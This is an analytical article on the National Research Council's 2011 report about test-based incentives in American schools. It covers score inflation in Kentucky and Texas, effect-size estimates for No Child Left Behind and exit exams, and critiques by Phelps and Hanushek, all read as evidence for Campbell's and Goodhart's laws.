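# The National Research Council's 2011 report on test-based incentives as evidence for Campbell's and Goodhart's laws

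## What did the committee set out to study, and what do the two laws say?

The National Research Council's *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) reviews research on what happens when rewards and penalties in schools depend on test scores. The US national academies of sciences and engineering advised the federal government through the Council, which assigned the review to a committee of academics and education officials led by the sociologist Michael Hout. People who write about measurement cite the report as evidence for Campbell's law and Goodhart's law. Both hold, roughly, that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it to judge or influence others.

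The committee found that test-based incentives had raised learning a little in some programmes and hardly at all in others, as measured by tests with no reward or penalty attached. It also reviewed other researchers' studies in which scores on the tests tied to incentives had risen faster than students' knowledge.

### How American tests acquired consequences

In 1965 Congress passed the Elementary and Secondary Education Act, whose Title I pays for extra help in schools with many poor children. Testing for accountability grew out of that law and the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that began a few years later. At first neither carried an explicit reward or penalty.

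Students were the first to face consequences for test results. During the minimum competency movement of the 1970s, some states began to withhold diplomas, or promotion to the next grade, from students who failed a test of basic skills. High school exit exams continue that idea. *Do High-Stakes Tests Improve Learning?*, an article on the committee's study in *Issues in Science and Technology*, counted twenty-five states that required students to pass an exit exam to graduate.

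Pressure on schools built more slowly. When Congress renewed the 1965 law in 1988, it required Title I schools with flat or falling scores to file improvement plans with their districts. The 1994 renewal required states to write standards for what students should know and to report results against them. Some states and cities went further on their own. Kentucky ran a high-stakes state test in the early 1990s, Texas used its exam to judge the quality of schools, and Chicago started its own accountability programme in 1996. Daniel Koretz, a testing researcher who later sat on Hout's committee, observed in *Using Student Assessments for Educational Accountability* (1996) that many reforms of the time relied on test-based accountability as their main tool.

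The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 (NCLB) made penalizing schools national policy. Schools and districts had to increase the share of their students who reached a level called "proficient" or face sanctions, which could end in a school being restructured. Interest in judging individual teachers also grew, because new statistical methods called value-added models were meant to separate a teacher's contribution to scores from differences among students. The committee covered this history in a few pages and admitted that it had condensed a "complicated and fitful" story.

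### Who wrote the report, and why

The project began in 2002 in the Council's Board on Testing and Assessment, while NCLB was still new. In the report's preface, Hout and the study director, Stuart Elliott, recalled that board members from different disciplines saw test-based incentives differently. The board became interested in an "apparent tension" between research in economics and educational measurement over whether test-based accountability could raise achievement.

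Hout and Elliott credited three board members with the key impetus, and two of them illustrate the tension rather well. Edward Lazear, an economist, went on to publish a model in which incentives lead some teachers to work harder and others to leave, so that the average teacher gets better at raising test scores. Koretz had spent years asking whether higher scores mean more learning in the first place. (The third was the law professor Christopher Edley.)

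The board held workshops in 2003 and 2005, and the Council appointed the committee in early 2007 with money from the Carnegie Corporation and the Hewlett Foundation. Seventeen people served on it, though two left before the end. They included the psychologist Edward Deci, known for experiments on how rewards affect motivation; George Baker of Harvard Business School, who had worked on the theory of incentive contracts; the economist Kevin Lang; and several testing specialists besides Koretz, among them Lorrie Shepard and Brian Stecher. Members had therefore written a fair part of the research under review, especially the studies of inflated scores, many of which are Koretz's. Such overlap is common on expert panels, and outside reviewers read the draft, but it makes the report less independent as confirmation of those studies.

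The National Research Council released the report on 26 May 2011, nine years after the first discussions. Few of the studies it covers existed when the board started.

The committee considered only test-based incentives, meaning explicit rewards or penalties for a school, teacher or student that depend on test results. This excluded policies that only publish each school's scores. The committee acknowledged that publishing scores can motivate teachers and create political pressure for reform, but said it lacked the capacity to cover the practice. It also focused on research that supports causal conclusions about the overall effect of an incentive.

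The National Research Council committee wrote that it had not conducted the study "as a critique or evaluation of NCLB", and that it saw the law as one step in a longer trend. Yet NCLB is among the fifteen programmes it focused on, and the first of the committee's two formal conclusions mentions the law by name. The disclaimer seems to describe the study's purpose. Members collected other researchers' estimates of NCLB's effect on achievement, but did not judge the law as a whole.

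After an introduction, chapter 2 covers basic research on incentives from economics and psychology. Chapter 3 covers tests as measures of performance, including the studies of score inflation. Chapter 4 reviews how incentive programmes affected achievement and graduation, and chapter 5 gives recommendations. Anyone who cites the report for "small gains and inflated scores" is combining a finding from chapter 4 with one from chapter 3, and the two rest on different studies and methods.

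### The vocabulary of testing

A test's domain is all the knowledge and skill in a subject at a given level, such as eighth-grade mathematics in a single state. No test of reasonable length can cover the whole domain, so test-makers take a sample. The National Research Council committee asked readers to imagine a test whose questions reflect three-quarters of the domain and leave out the rest, typically the parts that require more complex thinking.

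A test becomes high-stakes when the state attaches a reward or penalty to the results, as with an exit exam that students must pass to get a diploma. A low-stakes test covers the same subject without a reward or penalty. Researchers use it to check the high-stakes results, because teachers have much less reason to train students for its particular questions.

In the United States the usual check is NAEP, which has no consequences for schools or students. If a state's own eighth-grade mathematics scores jump, a researcher can see whether its NAEP scores in the same subject and grade rose too. A handbook chapter, *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (2026), describes NAEP as "low-stakes, but not no-stakes", presumably because officials still care how their state compares with others.

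Score inflation occurs when scores rise more than knowledge of the whole domain. In one of the committee's examples of narrow preparation, a student can memorise the two sets of right-triangle side ratios that appear most often in test questions without ever learning the Pythagorean theorem. That student would score higher on the familiar test but couldn't solve problems that used other ratios.

The last term is effect size, the difference a programme makes, expressed in standard deviations of student scores. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and dividing by it lets researchers compare programmes that used different tests. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 100 points and a programme raises the average by 8, the effect size is 0.08, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

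### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

The American psychologist Donald Campbell worked on methods for evaluating social programmes. Campbell's law comes from his paper in a 1975 conference volume, which a journal reprinted as Campbell (1979), *Assessing the impact of planned social change*. He wrote that the more a quantitative social indicator is used for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He spoke of "laws" in the plural, limited them to "the U.S. scene", and described his evidence as mostly anecdotal.

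One of Campbell's cases shows why he counted two laws. Some cities judged their police by the clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Officers could raise the rate by not recording complaints they were unlikely to solve, which made the rate inaccurate. They could also offer a burglar caught in the act a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which the burglar had probably not committed. Such deals made the rate inaccurate and also led the courts to deliver worse justice.

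Campbell applied the idea to schools. In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors taught struggling students and earned money based on how much each student's test scores rose. An outside evaluator found that the contractors had taught the answers to specific questions on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators as long as teachers taught normally and aimed at general competence. He argued that once scores become the goal of teaching, they lose their value as indicators and also distort education. *Holding Accountability to Account* (Rothstein, 2008), which the committee drew on, likewise took Campbell's specific concern to be accountability and control systems.

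Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit, and Charles Goodhart, in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". His first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), reposted on a central banking blog, gives the background. Central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they set targets for the quantity of money. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other disturbances could account for some of this, but the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

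At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart summed this up by saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and was surprised that people took it seriously. He said his remark rested on "limited empirical observation", whereas the Lucas critique in economics, which holds that people change their behaviour when policy changes, came out of a deeper analysis.

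Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her paper was about audit in British universities, and the sentence referred to examination performance, according to FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*. Goodhart regarded it as a restatement of the same concept, but it changes the subject from a relationship between two quantities to the quality of a measure, which brings it closer to Campbell's law. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) remarked that people have stretched the term so far that its meaning may now be ambiguous, and that Campbell's law arguably has the better claim to have come first.

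The two original claims overlap but differ. Suppose that, before any penalties, students who score well on a state's mathematics test also tend to know the rest of the subject well, which is a statistical regularity of the kind Goodhart described. If the state then penalises schools for low scores and the link between scores and wider knowledge weakens, Goodhart's law has held, even if nobody cheated and students learn as much as before. Campbell's law covers this damage to the score but also predicts harm to teaching, such as lessons narrowing to what the test contains. Campbell also expected more corruption the more weight a decision puts on the indicator, a relationship absent from Goodhart's sentence. A gap between two sets of test scores can therefore be evidence for Goodhart's claim and the first half of Campbell's, but the prediction about teaching needs evidence about what happens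 in classrooms.

In its chapter on basic research, the National Research Council committee mentioned Campbell but not Goodhart. On page 16, after examples such as surgeons who avoid risky patients when hospitals penalise high death rates, it wrote that incentives typically distort performance measures. It called this "a version of the phenomenon sometimes referred to as Campbell's law" and quoted Campbell's 1975 paper. The report's reference list includes that paper but nothing by Goodhart or Strathern, so writers who cite the report in support of Goodhart's law seem to be making the connection themselves.

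The connection is reasonable because the same chapter contains something close to Goodhart's idea under another name. Using Baker's theoretical work, the committee distinguished an overall correlation between a measure and the outcome people want from a correlation "at the margin". Without incentives, high scores may generally go along with good schooling. But an incentive helps only if the extra things people do to raise scores also improve schooling, and often they do not. The committee called this "gaming", and gave the example of test preparation classes in which students learn when to guess and when to skip a question.

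## How do incentives inflate test scores, and what evidence did the report cite?

Teachers can game a test because it covers only part of its subject and they can often predict which part. The National Research Council committee described four stages at which test-makers narrow the material. They first define the domain, deciding whether to include only what most schools in the state already teach or also what people think schools should teach. They then write a framework that lists the content and skills to test. A history framework might list names and the order of events, or the ability to connect those facts to ideas such as rights and democracy. Next, they write specifications that set how many questions will deal with decimals or percentages, how many will be multiple-choice, and whether students may use a calculator. Finally, they draft the questions, try them out on students and keep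 the best.

Test development tends to leave out skills that require complex thinking. It is easier to check whether a student has understood the main topic of a passage than whether the student can connect its parts or apply it to a real situation. Questions that test these harder skills are also more difficult to write and less likely to be kept after the trial.

This does little harm while nothing depends on the score. A poll of a thousand voters can be a good guide to an election, but not if one candidate finds out who they are and campaigns only to them.

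### A worked example

The committee's hypothetical test, which covers three-quarters of a subject, shows how scores can stop matching students' knowledge of the whole subject. The committee gave no scores for it, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose students at a school would score 60 out of 100 on every part of eighth-grade mathematics, and therefore 60 on both the state test and an ideal test of all of it. The state then introduces penalties for low scores, and teachers move lesson time from the untested quarter to the tested three-quarters. Students now score 68 on the tested part but would score only 44 on the rest.

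Their knowledge of the whole subject is the weighted average of the two parts:

(0.75 × 68) + (0.25 × 44) = 51 + 11 = 62

The test score has risen by 8 points and knowledge of the subject by 2, so the other 6 points are score inflation. In general, inflation equals the untested share of the subject multiplied by the difference between the changes in the tested and untested parts, here 0.25 × (8 + 16) = 6.

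How much students really learned depends on the part that nobody tests:

| Score on the untested part, from 60 to | Score on the whole subject, from 60 to | Real gain | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 68 | 8 | 0 |
| 60 | 66 | 6 | 2 |
| 44 | 62 | 2 | 6 |
| 36 | 60 | 0 | 8 |

State officials would see the same 8-point rise in all four cases.

The example also shows why Baker's distinction between overall and marginal correlation matters. Before the penalties, the test score exactly reflected knowledge of the whole subject, so a check would have found nothing wrong. Once teachers responded to the penalties, each extra point on the test came with only a quarter of a point of extra knowledge. Baker's analysis implies that the less closely a measure aligns with the true value of the work, the less weight an organisation should give it.

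An incentive may still be worthwhile even if it inflates scores. Students in the third row did learn something. The committee considered some distortion virtually unavoidable and thought evaluators should ask whether an incentive produces enough extra learning to justify its drawbacks.

### How schools raise scores

Moving lessons towards tested topics is probably teachers' most defensible response, since students do learn those topics. The committee thought it unreasonable to attach incentives to narrow tests and then criticise teachers for narrowing their lessons.

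Coaching on recurring question types is worse because it can raise scores without students knowing more, even about the tested topics. Test-makers often repeat themselves, and some questions differ from earlier ones only in minor details. Teachers can drill students on released questions, show them how to eliminate wrong answers, or train them to write whatever the scoring guide rewards. With such coaching, some of the rise from 60 to 68 in the worked example would not reflect learning, so the simple model can understate inflation.

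Other tactics depend on how officials use scores to judge a school. If they use the percentage of students who pass, a school gains most by focusing on students just below the pass mark. The committee cited Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), who compared Chicago scores before and after both the start of the city's own programme in 1996 and the arrival of the NCLB requirements in 2002. They divided students into ten groups by achievement. The third and fourth groups from the bottom gained most, the top group gained little or nothing, and the bottom two either did not improve or declined. Reback (2008) found a similar pattern in Texas in the 1990s, where students on the edge of passing improved most.

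This kind of gaming differs from score inflation as defined here because students near the pass mark may really have learned more, even though the pass rate exaggerates how much the whole school improved. Schools seem to change their behaviour when the indicator changes. North Carolina ran a programme based on score gains alongside NCLB, which used pass rates. The committee described research by Ladd and Lauen, who found that schools facing sanctions under NCLB raised the scores of lower-performing students, while those facing sanctions under the state programme also raised the scores of stronger students.

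A school can raise its average score without any teaching by keeping weak students away from the test. The committee also listed serving high-calorie meals on test days, helping students during the test and changing their answers afterwards. Its sources included *Rotten Apples*, Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt's 2003 investigation of teacher cheating. Teachers rarely stood to gain a large bonus or lose their licence, but the committee took the cheating research as a sign that some teachers react very strongly even to incentives that look small.

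### Kentucky's state test

Kentucky was a good place to check a high-stakes test against NAEP. Its 1990 education reform created the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), which Education Week (1995) described as a battery of essays, physical tasks and collected classwork, unlike the usual multiple-choice exams. Education Week (1998) reported that teachers across the state could share millions of dollars in bonuses, while schools that fell short could face sanctions such as outside intervention.

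In a 1998 RAND study, *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Koretz and Sheila Barron asked how much of the large rise in KIRIS scores represented real learning. NAEP was a fair check because Kentucky had designed KIRIS partly to reflect NAEP's frameworks, the documents that list what NAEP covers.

Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores on KIRIS rose very fast, with no matching gain on NAEP. Fourth- and eighth-grade mathematics scores rose on both tests, but the NAEP gains were about a quarter as large. High school students' large KIRIS gains in reading and mathematics also did not appear in their scores on the ACT, a college admissions test. The ACT measures somewhat different things, but the National Research Council committee judged that the two tests overlap enough that a real improvement should have appeared on both.

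Kentucky's NAEP gains in mathematics were also typical of other states, so even the quarter of the gains that also appeared on NAEP may have had little to do with Kentucky's incentives. Because KIRIS relied heavily on essays and practical tasks, the results suggest that replacing multiple-choice questions does not by itself prevent score inflation.

Kentucky's teachers were sceptical of the gains as well. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) asked educators how much each of seven factors had contributed to higher scores at their own schools. More than half of the teachers said familiarity with KIRIS had contributed a great deal, and more than half said the same of practice tests and preparation materials. Only 16 percent said broad improvements in knowledge and skill had contributed a great deal. A survey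 in Maryland produced very similar answers.

Surveys like this can show how inflation happens, but they can't measure it. Teachers who dislike a test have a reason to play down what it achieved. Lorrie Shepard, a committee member, acknowledged in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that policymakers who think teachers are resisting accountability will want independent confirmation of what students have learned.

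### The "Texas miracle"

Texas fully implemented the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) in 1994. Students had to pass it to graduate, and the results affected how officials judged teachers and schools. Scores rose so much that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains with NAEP results.

Fourth-grade reading allows the clearest comparison because both sets of scores cover 1994 to 1998. The average NAEP score rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white students and 0.15 for students of colour, while TAAS gains ranged from 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the group. NAEP reading scores had also risen nationally, so Texas's NAEP gains were not unusual.

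Texas did better in mathematics. Its fourth-grade NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations, well above the national trend, though its TAAS scores rose by much more. The size of the gap between the two gains is less certain in mathematics because Klein and colleagues had to compare NAEP results from 1992 to 1996 with TAAS results from 1994 to 1998.

The gap between black and white students also grew slightly on NAEP but shrank on TAAS. On NAEP, the average black fourth-grader in Texas was one standard deviation behind the average white student in reading in 1998, slightly further than in 1994. On TAAS, the gap was about half as large and had shrunk substantially. Klein and colleagues thought schools with many poor and minority students might be spending more time on test preparation. They also noted that TAAS may have been too easy for some students, which would narrow the gap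 by limiting the top scores. But an easy test would also have limited the overall gains, so it cannot explain why TAAS scores rose faster than NAEP scores.

An earlier, smaller study had prompted Klein and colleagues to make these statewide comparisons. In spring 1997 they gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the students had taken TAAS. Schools that did well on one of these outside tests tended to do well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. But a school's average score in TAAS mathematics had almost no relationship with its average on the outside mathematics test (0.02). Klein and colleagues warned that these schools did not represent Texas.

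Lorence, in *Texas TAAS Scores Revisited*, repeated this kind of check with data on all eligible public school students. TAAS scores had moderate to high correlations with scores on the Stanford-9, a commercial test, and poorer students scored lower on TAAS, whereas Klein and colleagues had found almost no link with poverty. These findings are a strong answer to the 20-school result, but they don't explain why gains differed between TAAS and NAEP. If coaching adds eight points to every student's score, the students' ranking and the correlation with another test don't change. Lorence showed that TAAS ranked students reasonably well by what they knew, which is the same kind of evidence as Baker's overall correlation.

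Other evidence also suggested that the gains didn't carry over. Haney reported in *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education* that the share of students passing all three TAAS exit tests rose by 20 percent between 1994 and 1997. Over the same period, the share passing all three parts of a Texas college-readiness test fell from 65.2 to 43.3 percent. Pass rates depend partly on who takes a test, so this is weaker evidence than the NAEP comparison, but it's hard to reconcile with a large improvement in learning.

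### Giving students the old test again

NAEP and a state test never cover exactly the same material, so some difference in gains could arise without score inflation. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) reduced this problem by studying a large urban district that had replaced one standardised test with another. Four years after the change, they gave students the old test again.

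Scores on the new test had risen since its introduction, while scores on the old one had fallen. If the rise had come from better general knowledge of the subject, scores on the old test should not have fallen. More likely, teachers and students had become used to the new test. This fits a wider pattern that Robert Linn, one of the researchers, later described, in which average scores on state accountability tests tend to rise for the first three or four years and then level off.

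The results were preliminary. Education Week's *Question & Answer* (1991), an interview with Koretz, explained that the team had looked at several districts over four years and found wide gaps, but had so far presented results only for third-graders in one of them.

Later national figures suggest that inflation is not always so severe. The National Research Council committee cited a 2008 Center on Education Policy comparison of state test and NAEP results from 2003 to 2007. Reading and mathematics scores generally rose on both, though gains tended to be smaller on NAEP. The exception was eighth-grade reading, where fewer states showed gains on NAEP than on their own tests. Kentucky and Texas may therefore be closer to the worst cases than to typical ones.

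The committee excluded this comparison and the Texas study by Klein and colleagues from its causal review in chapter 4 because neither had a control group, but it cited both in chapter 3 as evidence on inflation. This is partly defensible, since showing that one score has risen faster than another doesn't require a control group.

A comparison of two tests can show that scores rose more than knowledge did, but it can't establish that the rewards and penalties caused this. In the causal review, researchers could compare both kinds of test for the programmes in Chicago and Kenya.

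### Phelps's objections

In *The Rot Festers*, a hostile review of the committee's report, Richard Phelps argued that lax security rather than high stakes causes score inflation. His main example came from John Cannell, a West Virginia doctor who discovered in the 1980s that every state using nationally normed tests claimed to be above the national average. States often ran these tests themselves and reused the same questions for years. According to Phelps, only one of the dozens of tests Cannell examined carried consequences. Phelps saw no sign of inflation in the SAT and ACT admissions tests or in occupational licensing exams, which have serious consequences and tight security.

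Phelps has found a gap in the evidence. NAEP has lower stakes than the Kentucky and Texas tests, but outsiders also control it more tightly, so a simple comparison can't separate the effect of stakes from the effect of looser control. Texas teachers, for example, gave TAAS to their own students, which left room for cheating.

Still, weak security can't fully explain the inflated scores. Texas used new questions every year, although Klein and colleagues noted that they closely resembled the old ones. Locked cabinets and outside supervisors can keep teachers from seeing questions early or changing answers, but not from dropping untested topics or drilling students on a predictable format. Kentucky's teachers attributed much of their score gains to practice and familiarity.

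The admissions tests are also a poor comparison, because their consequences fall mainly on the students, while NCLB penalised the schools that decide what to teach. Stakes and security probably work together, because high stakes create a motive to inflate scores and weak security makes some ways of doing so easier. Phelps accepted that stakes played a part in the cheating scandals then unfolding in Atlanta, Washington and Pennsylvania.

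Phelps also accused the committee of favouring its own members' work, which by his count made up 40 of its roughly 200 references. Members did work on much of this research: Koretz on the Kentucky studies and the retest, Shepard on the retest, and Brian Stecher on the Texas study and the Kentucky survey. Another article, *Source of Lake Wobegon*, complained that the retest's district and tests were not identified, which does make it hard for outsiders to check. But the committee also listed eight studies in which gains on high-stakes tests had not always carried over to other tests, and its members had helped write only two of those studies.

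Phelps also disputed the committee's proposed remedy, which was for researchers to check high-stakes results against low-stakes tests. Phelps feared that schools would run these extra tests with little security, and that opponents of testing could design them to discredit real gains. Those are reasonable concerns about a badly run check, but Phelps himself classifies NAEP as a secure test without inflation. The committee also cited work by Koretz and Anton Béguin on high-stakes tests with a built-in component for detecting inflation, which would give the check the same security as the test.

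## How much did students learn, and was the committee right to call it small?

To measure how much students learned because of incentives, researchers must estimate what the same students would have learned without them. The Kentucky and Texas comparisons don't provide that estimate, but Chapter 4 of the committee's report gathers studies that tried to make it.

### Which studies counted

The National Research Council committee accepted only studies that could support a causal conclusion about an incentive programme's overall effect. It rejected studies without a comparison group, including the US Department of Education's evaluation of NCLB, and studies that compared places with and without incentives but did not account for why some places had adopted them. It also left out programmes too new to have meaningful results.

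The committee also excluded regression discontinuity studies, which compare students who barely failed an exam with students who barely passed. The two groups should be almost identical apart from the consequences, so these studies give good evidence about what failing does to a student near the pass mark. The committee left them out because an exit exam might also make every student in the state work harder, and the comparison would miss that effect because it would influence both groups equally.

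Three of the fifteen remaining programmes involved penalties for schools: state programmes before NCLB, NCLB itself and Chicago's programme. State exit exams counted as the fourth, and the other eleven offered rewards to teachers, students or parents in the United States, India, Israel and Kenya. The committee used results from low-stakes tests wherever it could. Some researchers had reported only high-stakes results, and the National Research Council advised readers in a 2012 brief to give these less weight.

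The average effects, in standard deviations, were:

| Type of programme | Low-stakes tests | High-stakes tests, where no low-stakes result existed |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for schools | 0.04 to 0.22 | – |
| Exit exams | 0.00 | – |
| Rewards in the US | 0.01 and 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.06 |
| Rewards in other countries | 0.01 and 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.19 |

The committee doubted that the larger gains abroad were much evidence of how incentives would work in American schools. The Indian and Israeli results came from high-stakes tests. Teachers in India and Kenya were also absent a fifth to a quarter of the time, so incentives might work differently there.

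### Where the 0.08 comes from

The committee's preferred figure for school penalties, 0.08, appears in two analyses. One is Jaekyung Lee's 2008 meta-analysis of 14 studies, most of which used NAEP scores from the 1990s to compare states with different levels of test-based accountability. Lee calculated 76 effect sizes, which averaged 0.08. Of these, 66 were positive, two were zero and eight were negative.

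That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the 14 studies analysed the same NAEP scores from the same states. The committee described them as effectively several analyses of "a single big experiment". Lee also didn't report how many of the effects were statistically significant.

The other analysis concerns NCLB. The law applied to every state at once, so no state could serve as an untouched control. Dee and Jacob (2010), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, instead used states that already had similar penalties as the comparison group, reasoning that the law changed little there. For both these states and the others, they measured how far NAEP scores after 2002 departed from the earlier trend, and they estimated NCLB's effect as the difference between the two departures. A recession or a new set of national mathematics standards would affect both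 groups, so its effect should cancel out. But if NCLB also raised scores in the comparison states, that gain would cancel out too, and the estimate would be too low.

They estimated that by 2007 NCLB had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by 7.2 points, or 0.23 standard deviations. Their estimates were positive for eighth-grade mathematics and fourth-grade reading and negative for eighth-grade reading, but none of these three was statistically significant.

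The committee calculated the overall average itself, combining the four results to get 0.17 for mathematics, 0.00 for reading and 0.08 for both together. Dee and Jacob had put eighth-grade reading in an appendix because NAEP began testing representative state samples in that subject and grade only in 1998, which left two measurements before the law. The committee included it anyway so that both subjects and both grades would count equally. That was a fair choice for a summary figure, but the estimated gain in fourth-grade mathematics was almost three times the 0.08 average, and reading showed no gain on average.

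Wong, Cook and Steiner (2009) gave two higher estimates for NCLB. Their 0.12 came from a similar comparison between states but omitted eighth-grade reading, the one test on which Dee and Jacob found a negative effect. Omitting that test would raise Dee and Jacob's average too. Their 0.22 also omitted it and came from comparing public schools with private ones, many of them Catholic. Catholic schools were losing students around the start of NCLB because of the sexual abuse scandal, so changes in who attended which schools may have affected the comparison. Without these two figures, the estimates ranged from 0.04, for Chicago, to 0.08, the figure the committee chose.

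### Exit exams and cash rewards

The committee had only one study of how exit exams affect achievement. Grodsky, Warren and Kalogrides (2009) looked at NAEP's long-term results from 1971 to 2004 and found an average effect of 0.00 in reading and mathematics.

Warren and colleagues (2006) found that graduation rates fell by 2.1 percentage points in states that adopted harder exit exams. The effect disappeared when they also counted the GED, an equivalency certificate for people without a diploma, so some students may have switched from diplomas to GEDs. Dee and Jacob (2007), who also counted GEDs, found a fall of 0.6 points. The committee preferred the 2.1-point figure because people with ordinary diplomas do considerably better later on than people with GEDs.

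The American reward programmes did little to raise test scores. In Nashville, 296 middle school mathematics teachers volunteered for a three-year experiment, and researchers randomly chose which of them could earn bonuses of $5,000 to $15,000 a year for improving their students' scores on the state test. The average effect on that same test was 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Fifth-graders did gain in two of the three years, but when researchers followed one of those groups into the next year, the advantage had disappeared. Half the teachers dropped out of the experiment, mostly because they stopped teaching middle school mathematics in the district.

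A Texas programme looked more promising. It paid both teachers and students for good results on Advanced Placement exams, which cover college-level courses, and it also trained teachers and prepared younger students. The share of graduates with high scores on the SAT or ACT rose by two percentage points in the first year and by another point in each of the next two years. It's hard to tell how much of this rise was due to the payments, because the programme also provided so much other help.

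### What the committee concluded and recommended

The National Research Council committee first concluded that the programmes studied so far had not raised achievement enough to bring the United States close to the highest-achieving countries. Effects on low-stakes tests tended to be small, and for several programmes they were effectively zero. School penalties like those in NCLB produced some of the larger effects, around 0.08 standard deviations, mainly in elementary mathematics. The committee also concluded that exit exams, as states then ran them, lowered graduation rates by about two percentage points without raising achievement. Rewards for graduating seemed a possible alternative.

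The committee made three recommendations. Policymakers should support and evaluate new kinds of test-based incentives, without taking money from other school improvements. They and researchers should design programmes so that evaluators can compare approaches, such as rewarding schools or individual teachers. Researchers should also measure results with low-stakes tests that don't mimic the high-stakes ones, follow students' later education and work, and record how teaching changes.

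### Hanushek's critique

Eric Hanushek, an economist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, thought both conclusions were badly wrong. He had a stake in the question, having co-written a 2005 study that found state penalties for schools raised NAEP scores. His first comments were mild. He said in *Panel Finds Few Learning Benefits in High-Stakes Exams* (Sparks, 2011) that some form of accountability was "undoubtedly useful" but needed careful design. He was much harsher in *Grinding the Antitesting Ax* (2012), his critique of the report for the magazine Education Next, where he accused the committee of bias.

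Hanushek objected above all to the comparison with top-scoring countries. He argued that no single reform could close that gap, so the committee should have asked whether incentives were worth having. In an earlier response in Education Next, *The NRC Judges Test-Based Accountability*, he nearly called the comparison silly.

He was right about the wording of the conclusion. The committee put the gap at one standard deviation, more than ten times the 0.08 effect it found and far larger than the effect of any reform it mentioned. In chapter 4 it wrote that 0.08 was comparable to the effects of other promising interventions, but it left this out of the formal conclusion. It mentioned a Tennessee experiment in which smaller classes raised scores by 0.15 to 0.25, but noted that gains were much smaller when states cut class sizes everywhere. The committee was therefore justified in calling 0.08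 small compared with what politicians had hoped for, but someone who reads only the conclusion could easily think that other reforms had done better.

Hanushek also accused the committee of breaking its own rules. He wrote that a majority of Lee's 14 studies "would not come close" to supporting a causal conclusion. The committee maintained in one footnote that many of the 14 would qualify, but admitted in another that four did not fit its description of the group. Two of these compared states at a single point in time, and two dealt only with exit exams. One of the exit exam studies, by Brian Jacob in 2001, is on the committee's list of excluded research and is also among the 14 that produced the 0.08. So the committee applied its rules unevenly, though neither side went through the studies one by one to show how many would fail.

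It's less clear that this made the estimate too low, as Hanushek suspected. Removing weak studies could move an average in either direction, and the committee got the same figure from Dee and Jacob's data without using Lee's studies. Hanushek also wrote that the committee played up the 10 percent of studies with negative findings. That figure seems to refer to Lee's effect sizes, 11 percent of which were negative, and not to whole studies. Even without the negative effect sizes, the committee had good reason to call the results inconsistent, because Dee and Jacob found no average gain in reading and the American reward programmes achieved little.

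His criticism of the exit exam study is stronger. NAEP's long-term samples represent the whole country, not individual states, and the number of students tested in a typical state was very small. Most of the exams in the study were also very easy. By Hanushek's count, only 1 percent of the observations came from states whose exam was at ninth-grade level or above, as most exams were by 2012. With data like these, researchers could easily miss a real effect. The second conclusion therefore seems to combine lower graduation rates found for harder exams with a lack of achievement gains found mostly for easier ones. "No good evidence of higher achievement" would have been safer than "without increasing achievement". Hanushek accepted the two graduation studies as reliable, but he thought the students who lost a diploma would have gained less from it than the average graduate does.

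He estimated that a gain of 0.08 was worth about $14 trillion in present value, counting the extra economic output over 80 years. He assumed that the historical relationship between student achievement and national economic growth, which he had studied with the economist Ludger Woessmann, would continue. State exams, by contrast, cost an estimated $20 to $50 per student.

A small improvement for every student in the country can be valuable, but the $14 trillion depends on the gain lasting into adulthood and on higher scores causing growth, and the studies behind the 0.08 tested neither. NCLB's clearest effect was on nine- and ten-year-olds in one subject. The law also cost more than the price of its exams. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (Jacob and Dee, 2010) found that school districts spent significantly more in response to it. Hanushek was right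 that the committee didn't weigh benefits against costs in money, but wrong that it considered a narrower curriculum the most important cost. The committee thought the most important cost was the other school improvements that incentives might crowd out.

Hanushek misread the recommendations too. He wrote that the committee wanted to abandon current incentive programmes and never use tests "for any incentive or policy purposes", but the committee wrote that further investment in test-based incentives still seemed worthwhile. He also complained that the committee made no effort to say how such programmes could improve. Yet in chapter 5 it advises test-makers to cover more of each subject, vary the types of question and rarely reuse old ones. It also suggests using low scores to trigger a closer inspection of a school instead of an automatic penalty.

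The nearest thing to a reply to Hanushek came in autumn 2012, when Hout, Elliott and the writer Sara Frueh summarised the study in Issues in Science and Technology. They didn't mention him, but they wrote that the improvement from school incentives was "no less than that shown by other successful educational interventions", which gave his main point more prominence than it had in the report. They still found the improvement "strikingly small" given how much attention policymakers had paid to incentives for three decades, and they wanted to move "some of our eggs out of the incentives basket". Their argument for calling the gain small is better than the comparison with other countries, because it measures the gain against the effort.

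### What later research found

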